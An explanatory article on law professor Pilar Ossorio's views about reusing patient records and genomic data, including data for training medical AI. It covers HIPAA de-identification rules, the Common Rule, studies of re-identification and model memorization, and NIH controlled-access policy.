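# Pilar Ossorio on health data, privacy and de-identification in machine learning

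## Pilar Ossorio and the US rules on patient data

Pilar Ossorio is a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and bioethics scholar-in-residence at the Morgridge Institute for Research, a private nonprofit in Madison. Part of her work concerns the reuse of patient records and stored genetic data, including to train medical AI. She examines what removing names from the data achieves and what the people in it should have agreed to. Two sets of US federal rules govern most of these issues: the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which covers patient information, and the Common Rule, which covers research on human subjects.

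Ossorio began as a laboratory scientist and earned a doctorate in microbiology and immunology at Stanford in 1990. The Morgridge Institute for Research's *Pilar Ossorio* describes her early research on the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. During the 1990s she consulted for and then joined the federal program on the ethical, legal and social implications of the Human Genome Project, and in 1997 she earned a law degree at Berkeley. Her faculty biography, the University of Wisconsin's *Pilar Ossorio*, lists a four-year term, beginning in 2012, on the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, and five years of consulting on the Havasupai tribe's litigation over research.

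Since 2014 Ossorio has run a consultation service for scientists who meet ethical problems in their research. It had taken on more than 60 inquiries when the Morgridge Institute for Research profiled it in *Morgridge Bioethics*. A typical inquiry, according to the profile, is whether the lawful use of de-identified patient records is also ethically sound. The question fits her interests closely, but the institute worded it, and the profile does not include her answer.

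### The sources for her views

Her record on health data and machine learning is small, and some of it reaches the reader through other people's words.

- "Bodies of Data: Genomic Data and Bioscience Data Sharing" is a 2011 journal article, listed in the UW Law Digital Repository. She is its only author, which makes it the firmest evidence of her own position. Its subject is genomic data, and it predates most of today's medical AI.
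- The National Academies' *Ethically Leveraging Digital Technology for Health* covers a talk she gave at a 2020 workshop. Rapporteurs wrote the summary, so the phrasing is theirs.
- She has given press interviews. Robbins and Brodwin (2020), in *An invisible hand*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, paraphrased her on the line between research and hospital operations.
- A 2023 paper on the duties of companies that handle personal data carries her name and those of seven co-authors. It is evidence of what she was willing to sign, and nobody outside the group can tell which arguments began with her.
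- The Morgridge Institute for Research has published an unsigned summary, under her name, of a federally funded project on releasing genomic data. It describes a research plan more than a set of conclusions.

### How patient records become training data

A hospital's record system holds diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, scans and doctors' notes, nearly all of them tied to a patient and a date. To build a model that predicts blood clots, for example, engineers choose a group of past patients and a cut-off date for each. The records from before that date are the input, and the label is whether a clot followed. An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels, and the engineers then test it on patients they had held back. A 2014 grant abstract in the database Grantome describes such models more generally as taking in observable data and predicting something not yet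 observable, such as which patients are most at risk of a heart attack. Language models can also learn directly from the text of the notes. Either method needs many records, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Implementation Challenge* (2019) describes governments and others making health data increasingly available to the private companies able to build such systems. A patient's name adds almost nothing to a prediction, but dates, ages and places often improve it considerably, and these are the details the privacy rules restrict most after names and numbers.

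### The HIPAA Privacy Rule

The Privacy Rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs how certain organizations may use and disclose identifiable patient information. It binds health care providers that electronically conduct standard transactions such as billing, health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and the "business associates" that handle patient data on their behalf. Coverage depends on who holds the data. A heart-rate reading in a hospital's database falls under the rule, while the same reading in a fitness app usually does not.

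A hospital may use identifiable records to treat patients, collect payment and run its operations. To disclose them for someone else's research, it ordinarily needs each patient's signed permission, which HIPAA calls an authorization. The alternative is a waiver from an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects, or from a privacy board, which has a narrower job. Under section 164.512(i), the board must find that the disclosure poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. This requires adequate plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against improper reuse. It must also find that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, or without the identifiable information.

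The rule does not apply to de-identified data. The tests for de-identification appear in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. The text in force on July 16, 2026 has no amendments later than June 2013. It allows a hospital two methods of de-identifying data.

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, voice prints and full-face photographs. The hospital must also remove everything except the year from dates such as those of birth, admission, discharge and death, and group all ages over 89 as 90 or older. It must remove geographic details smaller than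 the state, but it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover holds more than 20,000 people. The final category is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

The checklist is easy to audit, but it removes useful information from the data. A model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days needs the time between admissions, which can't be calculated from the year alone.

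Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgment instead of the list. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and must document the methods and results behind that finding. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the expert to consider whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The same file could therefore pass if the hospital plans to send it to one company under tight security but fail if the hospital plans to post it online. The expert may allow exact dates or finer geography to stay in the data if the overall risk remains very small.

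Under both methods, the hospital may attach a code that lets it trace a record back to the patient, which is useful for adding later test results. The code must not derive from information about the patient, and the hospital must not disclose how to re-identify patients.

A limited data set falls between identifiable and de-identified data. It excludes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates, towns, ZIP codes and any unique codes not on the list of exclusions. It still counts as protected health information. A hospital may share it only under a data use agreement and for research, public health or health care operations (a hospital's own management and quality-improvement work).

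### The Common Rule

The Common Rule applies to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) defines a human subject as a living person in either of two situations. In the first, an investigator obtains information or specimens from the person through intervention or interaction, as in a drug trial or an interview. In the second, which matters for training data, an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates the person's *identifiable private information*. The regulation gives a medical record as its example of private information. The information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or may "readily" ascertain, whose it is.

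Unlike HIPAA's test, this one involves no list or expert and depends on whether the investigator can readily identify the person. The drafters expected its meaning to shift, so they told the agencies to reexamine it with specialists in data matching within a year and at least every four years after that. The definition has not changed. In the text in force on June 4, 2026, the sections on scope and definitions show no amendment after June 2018. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rule within the health department, did discuss the problem at a workshop. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) lists a session on how AI challenges existing notions of privacy and identifiability.

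Training a model on old records is secondary research, meaning research on data first collected for another purpose. Section 46.104 exempts much of it from the Common Rule's ordinary requirements of consent and full IRB review. One exemption covers information that is publicly available. Another applies if investigators record the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, and do not contact or re-identify them. A third covers identifiable health information where HIPAA already regulates the investigator's use of it for research, health care operations or public health. A hospital's own researchers can therefore work with named records and remain exempt, though they still have to satisfy HIPAA. A fourth covers certain federal research on data the government collected for other purposes.

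Two further exemptions rely on broad consent, which a person gives in advance to a described range of future studies. One covers storing identifiable data for later research and the other covers the research itself. Under section 46.116, the consent form must describe the types of future research, the information involved, whether others may receive it and how long it may be used, which can be indefinitely. If patients will not be told about each study, the form must state this and note that they might have refused some of the studies. An IRB then carries out a limited review, which includes checking that a new study falls within what people agreed to.

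If no exemption fits, an IRB can still waive consent on five conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk. It must be impracticable to carry out without the waiver, and also without using the information in identifiable form. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the subjects must receive relevant information afterward.

The rules on broad consent and waiver give hospitals a reason not to ask patients for broad consent. If a hospital asks and the patient refuses, an IRB may not later waive consent for secondary research on that patient's identifiable data. A hospital that never asks can still seek a waiver for all its patients.

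### Three versions of 100,000 records

Suppose a hospital gives a company 100,000 patient records to train a model that the company will own. HIPAA binds the hospital no matter who pays for the work. The Common Rule applies only when there is a federal connection, so the right-hand column assumes the company has a federal research grant. Without one, that column normally doesn't apply.

| What the hospital hands over | HIPAA Privacy Rule | Common Rule, with a federal grant |
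|---|---|---|
| Records with names | Authorization from each patient, or a waiver from an IRB or privacy board. No contract. | IRB review, with consent or a waiver. Limited review if patients gave broad consent. No contract. |
| Limited data set with dates and ZIP codes | A data use agreement. No authorization and no IRB. | Usually no consent and no IRB review, if the company cannot readily identify patients. No contract. |
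| De-identified records | No authorization, IRB or contract. | Usually no consent, IRB review or contract. |

If the records included names, the hospital would hardly try to collect 100,000 signatures, so it would seek a waiver. It would then have to explain why the company needs to know who the patients are. The company might need their identities to match the records to another hospital's, for example, but it rarely needs them for the training itself. The exemption for HIPAA-regulated research does not help a company that HIPAA does not cover. If the hospital receives more than a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data, HIPAA treats the transfer as a sale, and a waiver is no longer enough. Each patient must sign an authorization that discloses the payment.

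All this assumes that the company is doing research for its own purposes. A company working as the hospital's contractor on health care operations can receive named records under a business associate contract, without patient authorization or IRB review. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also allows a contractor to combine the records of several hospitals for analyses related to the hospitals' operations.

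Once the hospital reduces the file to a limited data set, a contract with the company replaces patient consent or a waiver. The contract must set the permitted uses and name who may receive the data. The company must promise to safeguard the records, report any use outside the agreement, bind its own agents to the same terms, and neither identify nor contact the patients. If the hospital learns of a pattern of violations and cannot stop it, it must cut off the data and report the company to the health secretary. The limit on payment still applies. The hospital may also hire a contractor to prepare the limited data set, so an outside firm can handle the file while it still contains names, without any patient's permission.

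The Common Rule has no category that matches the limited data set, so the company's researchers would have to ask whether they could readily identify the patients from dates and ZIP codes. If each record carries a code, guidance from OHRP (2018) is relevant. The office has long accepted that coded records collected for another purpose involve no human subject if the investigators cannot readily identify anyone, for instance because an agreement forbids the hospital to release the key. The data use agreement supports that conclusion but does not automatically establish it.

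Once the file is fully de-identified, HIPAA places no further requirements on the hospital or the company. The company may keep the records indefinitely, train other models on them or sell them. It has to promise not to identify patients only if the hospital writes that into a contract, whereas HIPAA requires this promise for a limited data set. State law may add duties, but under the federal rules the patients' protection depends on how well the hospital removed the identifiers.

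## What de-identification does and does not protect in training data

Ossorio spoke about machine learning in health care at a workshop on February 26, 2020. According to the summary in the National Academies' *An Examination of Emerging Bioethical Issues in Biomedical Research* (2020), much of her talk concerned the norms that apply once a hospital passes patient data to a company.

Ossorio said that data from ordinary care has less oversight than research data, although developers are eager to get it. Rules govern the sharing of research data, and participants in clinical trials increasingly know how others may use their information. She named Alphabet and Microsoft as companies that seek millions of medical images, with the accompanying records, from hospital archives. Patients expect a hospital to put their interests first, and they don't expect it to share their data beyond what their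 care requires. Technology companies have no commitment to put patients first. Drug companies are commercial too, but regulations protect their research participants and the future users of their products. In 2020, she said, developers of medical AI faced no comparable oversight.

Ossorio also discussed a 2019 proposal to widen the "circles of trust" around health data to include AI developers, but left open whether anyone should or could do this. Software companies often release a product quickly and correct it with user data, which may be acceptable for an app that recommends movies. But drugs and medical devices generally need evidence of safety and efficacy before they go on sale. In the closing chapter of the National Academies volume, Tania Simoncelli of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative recalls Ossorio and another speaker saying that widening the circle is not the solution, which is a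 firmer position than any in the summary of Ossorio's own talk.

In the panel discussion, the moderator asked what use transparency is to patients who cannot refuse. Ossorio replied that people often feel exploited when they have no real choice about sharing data and see no clear benefit. She still preferred openness, because people who know about a practice can campaign to change the law. But she did not think openness solved the deeper ethical problems, and she called it insufficient without data governance. She said license agreements should not lead individuals to give up all control. She also saw a need for rules to cover arrangements between a simple handover of data and a full research collaboration. Full collaboration often fails because the company wants to pursue questions that the hospital has no interest or expertise in.

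These concerns would remain even if de-identification worked perfectly, because none of them requires anyone to re-identify a patient. The summary includes no remark by Ossorio on how well de-identification works. The workshop's warnings about that came from Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine at Stanford, who spoke of "the end of anonymity" and described de-identification as a temporary state. Mello said it was "infinitely harder" for digital data than for tissue specimens because a company could, for example, match smartphone locations to hospital records and work out which clinics a patient had visited. Research protections assume that de-identified data pose no privacy risk, and Mello thought this needed reassessment.

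Whether Mello was right depends on the kind of harm. An attacker may link a de-identified record to a name or extract records from a trained model. A model can also expose or disadvantage people without anyone learning who they are.

### Linking records to names

Linkage compares medical data without names to a second dataset that has names and some of the same details. Suppose a hospital serves an area of 500,000 people and releases each patient's birth year, sex and diagnoses. About 80 possible birth years and two sexes make 160 combinations, so each combination fits about 3,100 people (500,000 ÷ 160). If a diagnosis occurs in 1 person in 3,000, about one person in the area fits all three facts. A Safe Harbor file can include all three.

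The result is an average, and it assumes that people are spread evenly across the birth years. For a patient who has the disease, the chance that nobody else in the group of 3,125 has it is about 35%. Even if only one record in the hospital's file matches, it may belong to the wrong person, because someone else with the same birth year, sex and disease may have gone to a different hospital or never seen a doctor about it.

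Even a unique record has no name on it. To identify the person, an attacker needs a second source that supplies the name, some reason to think the person is in the file, and a way to check the match. A Canadian broadcaster had all three. According to *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, it obtained a government database of drug reactions and matched the record of a deceased 26-year-old woman with published obituaries. *Musings on privacy issues in health research involving disaggregate geographic data* describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the obituaries left four candidates. The journalists identified the woman by contacting the families.

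Other data can make it easier to check whether a re-identification is correct. In 2016 the Australian health department published 30 years of de-identified billing records for a tenth of the population, nearly 3 million people. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague reported in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that a few mundane facts often isolated one patient. They identified some people by name from public information, and a related open dataset let them infer with high confidence that some of the matches were correct. Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless concluded that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", as *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) recounts.

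Attackers can use language models to guess details that a hospital has removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this on 222,949 clinical notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital. They removed identifiers with a standard automated tool, then trained a language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighborhood income level, and the year and month of the note. They searched a patient database for people who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best, this method found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate they achieved by always guessing the most common values.

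Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a considerable advantage by assuming access to a database of the complete patient population. Few outsiders have a list of a hospital's patients with their insurance and months of visit. But a real attacker might use social media to choose among the matches instead of picking at random. The researchers also applied their success rate to the whole US urban population and estimated that more than 800,000 people were exposed. That estimate is hard to accept because a larger database would contain more people who fit each set of predictions, which would lower the success rate.

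Their test of where patients lived is more troubling for Safe Harbor. They scored the model's predictions of each patient's borough by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.83 with the original notes and 0.78 after the tool had removed the identifiers. It still scored 0.59 when given only the diagnosis. Better scrubbing can't eliminate this signal without also removing the medical content.

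### Extracting records from a trained model

A model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them in response to the right prompt, even if the company releases only the model and not the records. Memorization is hard to test for in medicine because a good model also makes correct predictions about patients who were not in its training data. If it predicts insulin for a diabetic, it may only have learned how doctors treat diabetes. The better studies therefore compare the model's output for patients in the training data with its output for similar patients whom the researchers left out.

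In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on de-identified records for memorisation. They trained a small model on the coded histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Given a long stretch of a patient's history, the model predicted the next 100 events only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for training patients than for others.

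They then chose patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each patient's history, excluding the diagnosis, to single the patient out. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it, so training on a patient's record gave an attacker no advantage.

In another test, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so doing better than chance must come from memorization. The model's AUROC reached 0.549 for training patients and stayed at chance for the rest. When they deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorization. They concluded that the full model had memorized a little about the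 group but did not reliably disclose anything about an individual. However, the depression test used short prompts and could have missed diagnoses that came late in a patient's history.

In an earlier study of another model trained on MIMIC-IV, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) found that the risk depends on what the attacker already knows. They flagged a case when the model produced a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of attempts. They flagged no cases when they gave the model only the patient's age. When they gave it the first 50 codes of a patient's record, they flagged 202 cases for mental health alone, and about 72% of those predictions were correct.

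Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may be sound inference. But in one case the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record contained little beyond a history of falls. To test for memorization, they changed patients' ages and checked whether the prediction disappeared. In the two cases they present in detail, it held at similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern rather than memorized these patients. They still urge extra caution for the very old and for people with rare diagnoses, who are easier to identify if information leaks.

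The results are worse for models trained on doctors' notes with the identifiers left in. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients, all with at least one sensitive diagnosis. An attacker who knew only facts such as age, gender and occupation did no better than chance at recovering the diagnoses. With the details an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice), the attacker's AUROC rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. It was about 0.3 lower for matched patients outside the training data, so most of the success came from memorization.

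Two details make these figures less alarming. The scores cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which on average was about a third of them for either condition. Nearly 96% of the outputs to the appointment prompt contained passages copied from the patient's notes, but 36% of the copied text was standard template wording. Ronaghi and colleagues also say that their results may overstate the risk for models trained on de-identified notes. The patient's name, birth date and visit date led the model to the rest of the record, and Safe Harbor would have removed the name and everything but the year from each date.

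Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, also left the identifiers in the 10,000 Yale hospital records they used to train a model to diagnose patients. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers in 10,000 outputs. Most were dates or ages, but 901 were names. When they checked 200 outputs by hand, they found another 30 identifiers that their automated detection tool had missed. Hospitals use similar tools to remove identifiers from notes before training, so some are likely to get through.

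Models can also memorize de-identified text. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on de-identified hospital notes. Given the opening of a note, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) about 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the general-purpose model it was built on. Image generators can memorize patients' scans as well, and *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that larger datasets and smaller models reduce the problem. Even where de-identification does little to prevent extraction, it makes extraction much less useful, because an attacker who extracts a note still has to work out whose it is.

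### Harm without identification

Some harms come from inference rather than linkage or memorization. In one test by Tonekaboni and colleagues, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. They regarded this as reasonable medical inference, since low counts are common in people with HIV. An insurer or employer could use the same inference against someone whose records were never in the training data. Companies can draw similar conclusions from consumer data.

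A model can also disadvantage a whole group without anyone identifying a patient. At the 2020 workshop, the computer scientist Suchi Saria described a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care based on their past health costs. Health systems spent less on Black patients, who were often sicker, so the algorithm directed more help to white patients.

In the panel discussion, Ossorio traced such patterns to inequalities in society, in access to care and within the health care system, according to the National Academies summary. She thought machine learning could help find them, but said that vendors often restrict how outsiders can study their algorithms and sometimes treat the training data as a trade secret. Stricter de-identification would not help, and could make the bias harder to detect if it removed patients' neighborhoods.

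Differential privacy is a mathematical alternative to removing identifiers, and it has a similar limit. Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026), in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, advocate it for medical data. Take two datasets, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set *R* of possible results,

P[*M*(*s*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*s′*) ∈ *R*] + δ.

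When ε and δ are small, the results are almost equally likely whether or not any one person took part. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

Rahimian and colleagues give the example of a trial participant whose heart condition adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a stroke costing $30,000. An insurer that learned of the condition would add $600 to the premium. If the analysis of the trial is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the insurer starts from a general stroke risk of 0.01%, the trial results can raise its estimate by at most 0.01% × (e − 1), or about 0.017 percentage points, which would add about $5 to the premium.

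Differential privacy limits only what one person's participation reveals. If thousands of records show that a condition leads to strokes, an insurer can still raise the premium for everyone known to have it. The noise it adds also makes results less accurate. Large-scale use in health care remains rare.

### Whether de-identification is enough

The best-known defense of de-identification is that people rarely report real attacks. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, reviewed 65 medical papers and found few reports of anyone re-identifying patients from open health data. They also searched more than 10,000 US media outlets for the five years to September 2021 and found 186 stories about re-identification. Of these, 23 concerned actual cases, none involving health data. Over the same period, thieves took the health records of nearly 100 million people in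 data breaches, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's press release, *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022).

The study counted published reports rather than attempts, and a data broker that re-identified patients would have little reason to announce it. The study also excluded genomic data and events outside the United States, so it left out the Australian re-identifications, which fell within the period. The comparison with breaches is lopsided, because health care organizations must report any breach of identifiable records that affects 500 or more patients, whereas HIPAA does not regulate de-identified data. The search ended before large language models came into wide use.

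Even so, the study is reasonable evidence that open health data had not led to frequent public scandals. Seastedt and colleagues also cite *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* as showing that attacks very rarely succeed against data de-identified to modern standards. They point out that matching two records from the same patient does not by itself identify the patient. Other researchers had built a model that could tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, even if they were taken years apart, but an attacker would still need a name attached to one of the images.

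They also defend de-identification because patients lose out when hospitals don't share data. Much medical knowledge comes from studies of white men in a few rich countries, and tighter restrictions, they expect, would keep poorer countries out of the datasets that could correct this. De-identification also lets hospitals share old records without contacting every patient. The senior author, Leo Anthony Celi, has a stake in the argument because he helped create MIMIC, but the benefits are real. The extraction studies provide some independent support, since the most serious leaks came from models trained on data that still contained names and dates.

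Jiang and colleagues object that HIPAA treats data as either identified or de-identified, although the risk of re-identification varies by degree and grows as models improve. A hospital cannot recall a file it has already shared when someone invents a better attack. HIPAA's two de-identification methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, assess the records, and neither requires anyone to test a model later trained on them. Removing identifiers is also error-prone. Google canceled the release of a set of chest X-rays after finding patient information still in some images. Language models may remove identifiers more thoroughly, but *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that they can change clinically relevant facts in the notes.

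Neither side thinks the risk can fall to zero. Seastedt and colleagues want society to agree on an acceptable level, and Jiang and colleagues reply that patients who don't know about the risk have had no say in it. The evidence so far supports using de-identification as one safeguard among several, but not releasing a hospital from further duties once the identifiers are gone. In addition to de-identifying MIMIC, Celi's own team requires researchers to sign a data use agreement to obtain it. The team has also been working on controlled access, in which researchers could not download the data and administrators could monitor every query.

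## Biobank and genomic data: consent and controlled access

Genetics has long used the kind of controlled access that Celi's team has been developing for hospital records. Researchers apply to a repository, explain who will use the data and why, and accept limits before they receive any data. Ossorio's 2011 article is about what researchers do once they have the data, which is the weak point in this arrangement.

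### Why researchers share genomes through repositories

Most of the genetic variants behind common diseases change a person's risk only slightly, so geneticists need data from thousands of people to detect them. Few laboratories can recruit that many, and funders have pressed scientists to pool their data. In *A Double-Edged Sword*, Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues (2024) trace US data-sharing policy to the Human Genome Project, whose members agreed in the 1990s to put their sequences in the public domain. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, told scientists seeking $500,000 or more a year to plan for sharing their data or explain why they could not. In 2008 it created a central repository, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), for studies that scan many genomes for variants linked to a disease. Under the 2008 policy,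 more than 2,200 investigators used data from 304 studies and produced over 900 publications.

Posting the data online could break researchers' promises of confidentiality to participants, so controlled access was the favored compromise. The abstract of the NIH grant behind Ossorio's article, listed in Grantome, states that a whole human genome "probably cannot be anonymized".

Scientists who deposit a dataset with NIH pass on any limits in the participants' consent forms, such as a restriction to research on one disease. An applicant for the data then describes a project, and a data access committee compares it with those limits. NIH requires the applicant and the applicant's institution to agree to use the data only as participants consented, not to pass it to anyone outside the approved request, and to destroy it when the project ends.

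These promises matter more than they would in a clinical trial because the Common Rule may not apply. The University of Virginia tells its researchers that dbGaP, which holds coded data, does not currently involve human subjects research, based on advice OHRP gave NIH. Some datasets still require IRB approval. For the others, the agreement is the main link between a new study and the original consent.

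### The argument of "Bodies of Data"

According to the abstract of *Bodies of Data* (Ossorio 2011), biologists now often produce knowledge by analyzing large datasets, a change led by genomics. Scientists share these datasets through repositories, but the data come from people, whom Ossorio calls "data sources" and whose interests need protection. Controlled access is meant to protect those interests by letting a repository limit who uses the data and for what purpose.

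Ossorio says repositories can do this "in theory". She describes one controlled-access process in detail and examines how and why researchers fail to comply with the restrictions. She calls controlled access innovative but concludes that it may not protect data sources "the way policy makers intended".

This claim is narrower than the claim that controlled access fails. A committee can read consent forms correctly and reject unsuitable applicants, and the system can still break down a year later when an approved researcher tries a new analysis on data already stored on a university server. The argument also does not depend on re-identification, because a researcher can use the data for a purpose that participants ruled out without learning anyone's name.

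According to the grant abstract, Ossorio planned about 20 interviews with people who wrote data release policies, carried them out or worked under them, and she meant to use ideas from administrative law to develop alternatives. She wanted rapid, broad sharing that protected participants, with oversight that placed as little administrative burden on scientists as possible. These were the aims of a pilot project, not its findings, but they are hard to reconcile with wanting to withhold the data.

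### How well the limits hold

By 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for controlled-access data, and its own list of incidents included several failures. In one, NIH had shared data from 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing. In another, a researcher mistakenly uploaded human DNA sequences to an open database because NIH's software filter was inactive.

These errors were made in depositing data, whereas Ossorio was concerned with the researchers who receive it. Misuse by recipients is harder to count. NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* requires them to report inadvertent releases and security breaches, but a researcher who runs a forbidden analysis has reason to hide it.

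In January 2026, the *New York Times* reported a more serious case. Children and their families had contributed DNA to the ABCD Study, a federal project on adolescent brain development, and other researchers had used it to publish "race science" claims about intelligence. Lauren Hammer Breslow and Vanessa Smith, who both work on research oversight, respond in the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026) by calling on repositories to verify who is requesting data, conduct audits, make copying technically harder and punish misuse. They also object that review boards may class DNA studies as minimal risk by considering the act of giving a sample rather than what the data could later reveal. Bioethics Today's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* attributes the vulnerability to open science itself, which assumes that everyone who uses shared data has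 similar values and will be accountable for what they do.

In April 2026 there were reports that commercial websites outside the UK had listed de-identified data from participants in UK Biobank, a large store of health and genetic data for research.

NIH has since tightened its rules. In September 2025 it issued common security and operating standards for its repositories (NIH, 2025), and in December it proposed a broader controlled-access policy (NIH, 2025). Fourteen years after Ossorio's article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still thought NIH's monitoring was inadequate. The draft policy cites the office's recommendation that NIH proactively and comprehensively monitor whether researchers comply with its security and data management measures.

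### The Havasupai case

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood samples for DNA research on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples, without the tribe's knowledge or approval, to study other subjects, including schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Tribe members sued Arizona State University, which settled in 2010, paying a total of $700,000 to 41 of them and returning the samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether consent to diabetes research also covers other studies.

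According to a profile by the Morgridge Institute for Research, Ossorio consulted on the case from 2005 to 2010, and the settlement favored the tribe. The profile does not include her advice or what she concluded from the case.

Removing names would not have resolved the tribe's objections. A study of where the Havasupai came from is about them as a people, whether the samples carry names or numbers. A finding about inbreeding reflects on every member, including those who gave no blood. Researchers could also have withheld the tribe's name, which might have spared it some public stigma, but a migration study makes little sense without saying who migrated. Even with the tribe's name hidden, members would have contributed to research they would have refused.

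De-identification could even have weakened the tribe's position, since the Common Rule would then generally not have required consent for a new topic.

A broad consent form that named psychiatric and ancestry research as possible uses would have helped more, because members could have declined. But individual consent can't fully solve the problem in a small community, because results from the members who agree also describe those who refuse. Requiring approval from the tribe as a body would address this, but it would also give tribal leaders power over members who want to take part.

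NIH has partly accepted that removing names is not enough. Since 2014, its genomic policy has required researchers to seek consent for future use of newly collected specimens, even de-identified ones. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues point out that, oddly, this extra protection covers de-identified specimens but not de-identified data. In 2015, the health department proposed extending the Common Rule to all de-identified specimens, but dropped the idea after commentators warned that it would make research more expensive and less common.

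The December 2025 draft would go further on genomic data. If researchers collected specimens after 2015 without consent for use and sharing, they could not share the resulting data. For data types that the draft does not automatically protect, possible "group harm" would count as a reason for controlled access. This provision comes closer to addressing the Havasupai complaint than any rule about identifiers does. But controlled access only means that somebody reviews each request, and the reviewers would still have to recognize that a proposed study would offend the people it describes.

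### From datasets to trained models

Ossorio's abstract is about datasets and the researchers who use them. Applying her argument to machine learning is an inference, but trained models make it harder to enforce the limits she discusses on who may use data and for what purpose.

The first difficulty is that a model's purpose can change after a committee approves its training. A committee can check a proposed diabetes study against a consent form that allows only diabetes research. But suppose a team trains a general model on thousands of genomes to learn which sequences tend to occur together, and plans to use it for diabetes. Another team could later adapt the model to predict psychiatric risk or ancestry with a modest amount of new data. If the agreement covered only the dataset, no one would need the committee's approval for the second use.

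Models are also easy to copy. A repository that discovers misuse can cut off a researcher's access and demand that the data be destroyed. But a model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can use the model without applying to the repository. If scientists had trained a model on data from the Havasupai samples, returning the blood would not have affected the model.

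NIH addressed copying in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice issued on March 28, 2025. It classed generative AI models developed from controlled-access data, including their parameters, as "data derivatives". Approved researchers may train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew a project that is about to expire. NIH also forbids researchers to enter controlled-access data into public AI tools.

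Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the limits on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause. NIH worried that models might memorize and leak data, and it asked for advice on how large this risk is and how to reduce it.

The pause is blunt because it applies equally to models that have memorized thousands of records and models that have memorized none. The tests on hospital data suggest that differences in memorization can be large. The pause also makes published work harder for outside scientists to check. There is still a good case for caution, since NIH cannot recall a model that people have already copied, and participants cannot change their DNA.

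A bigger problem is that leakage and misuse are separate risks. If developers learned to train models that memorize nothing about any individual, NIH's stated reason for the pause would be gone, but a model could still predict traits that the participants never agreed to let anyone study. The present rule offers some protection against this because it limits models to approved users, but a future rule that released any model passing a leakage test would remove that protection.

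The rule also relies on researchers to delete their models when a project closes, which is difficult for outsiders to verify. NIH has extended its restrictions to models, but it still depends on researchers' compliance, which Ossorio questioned in 2011.

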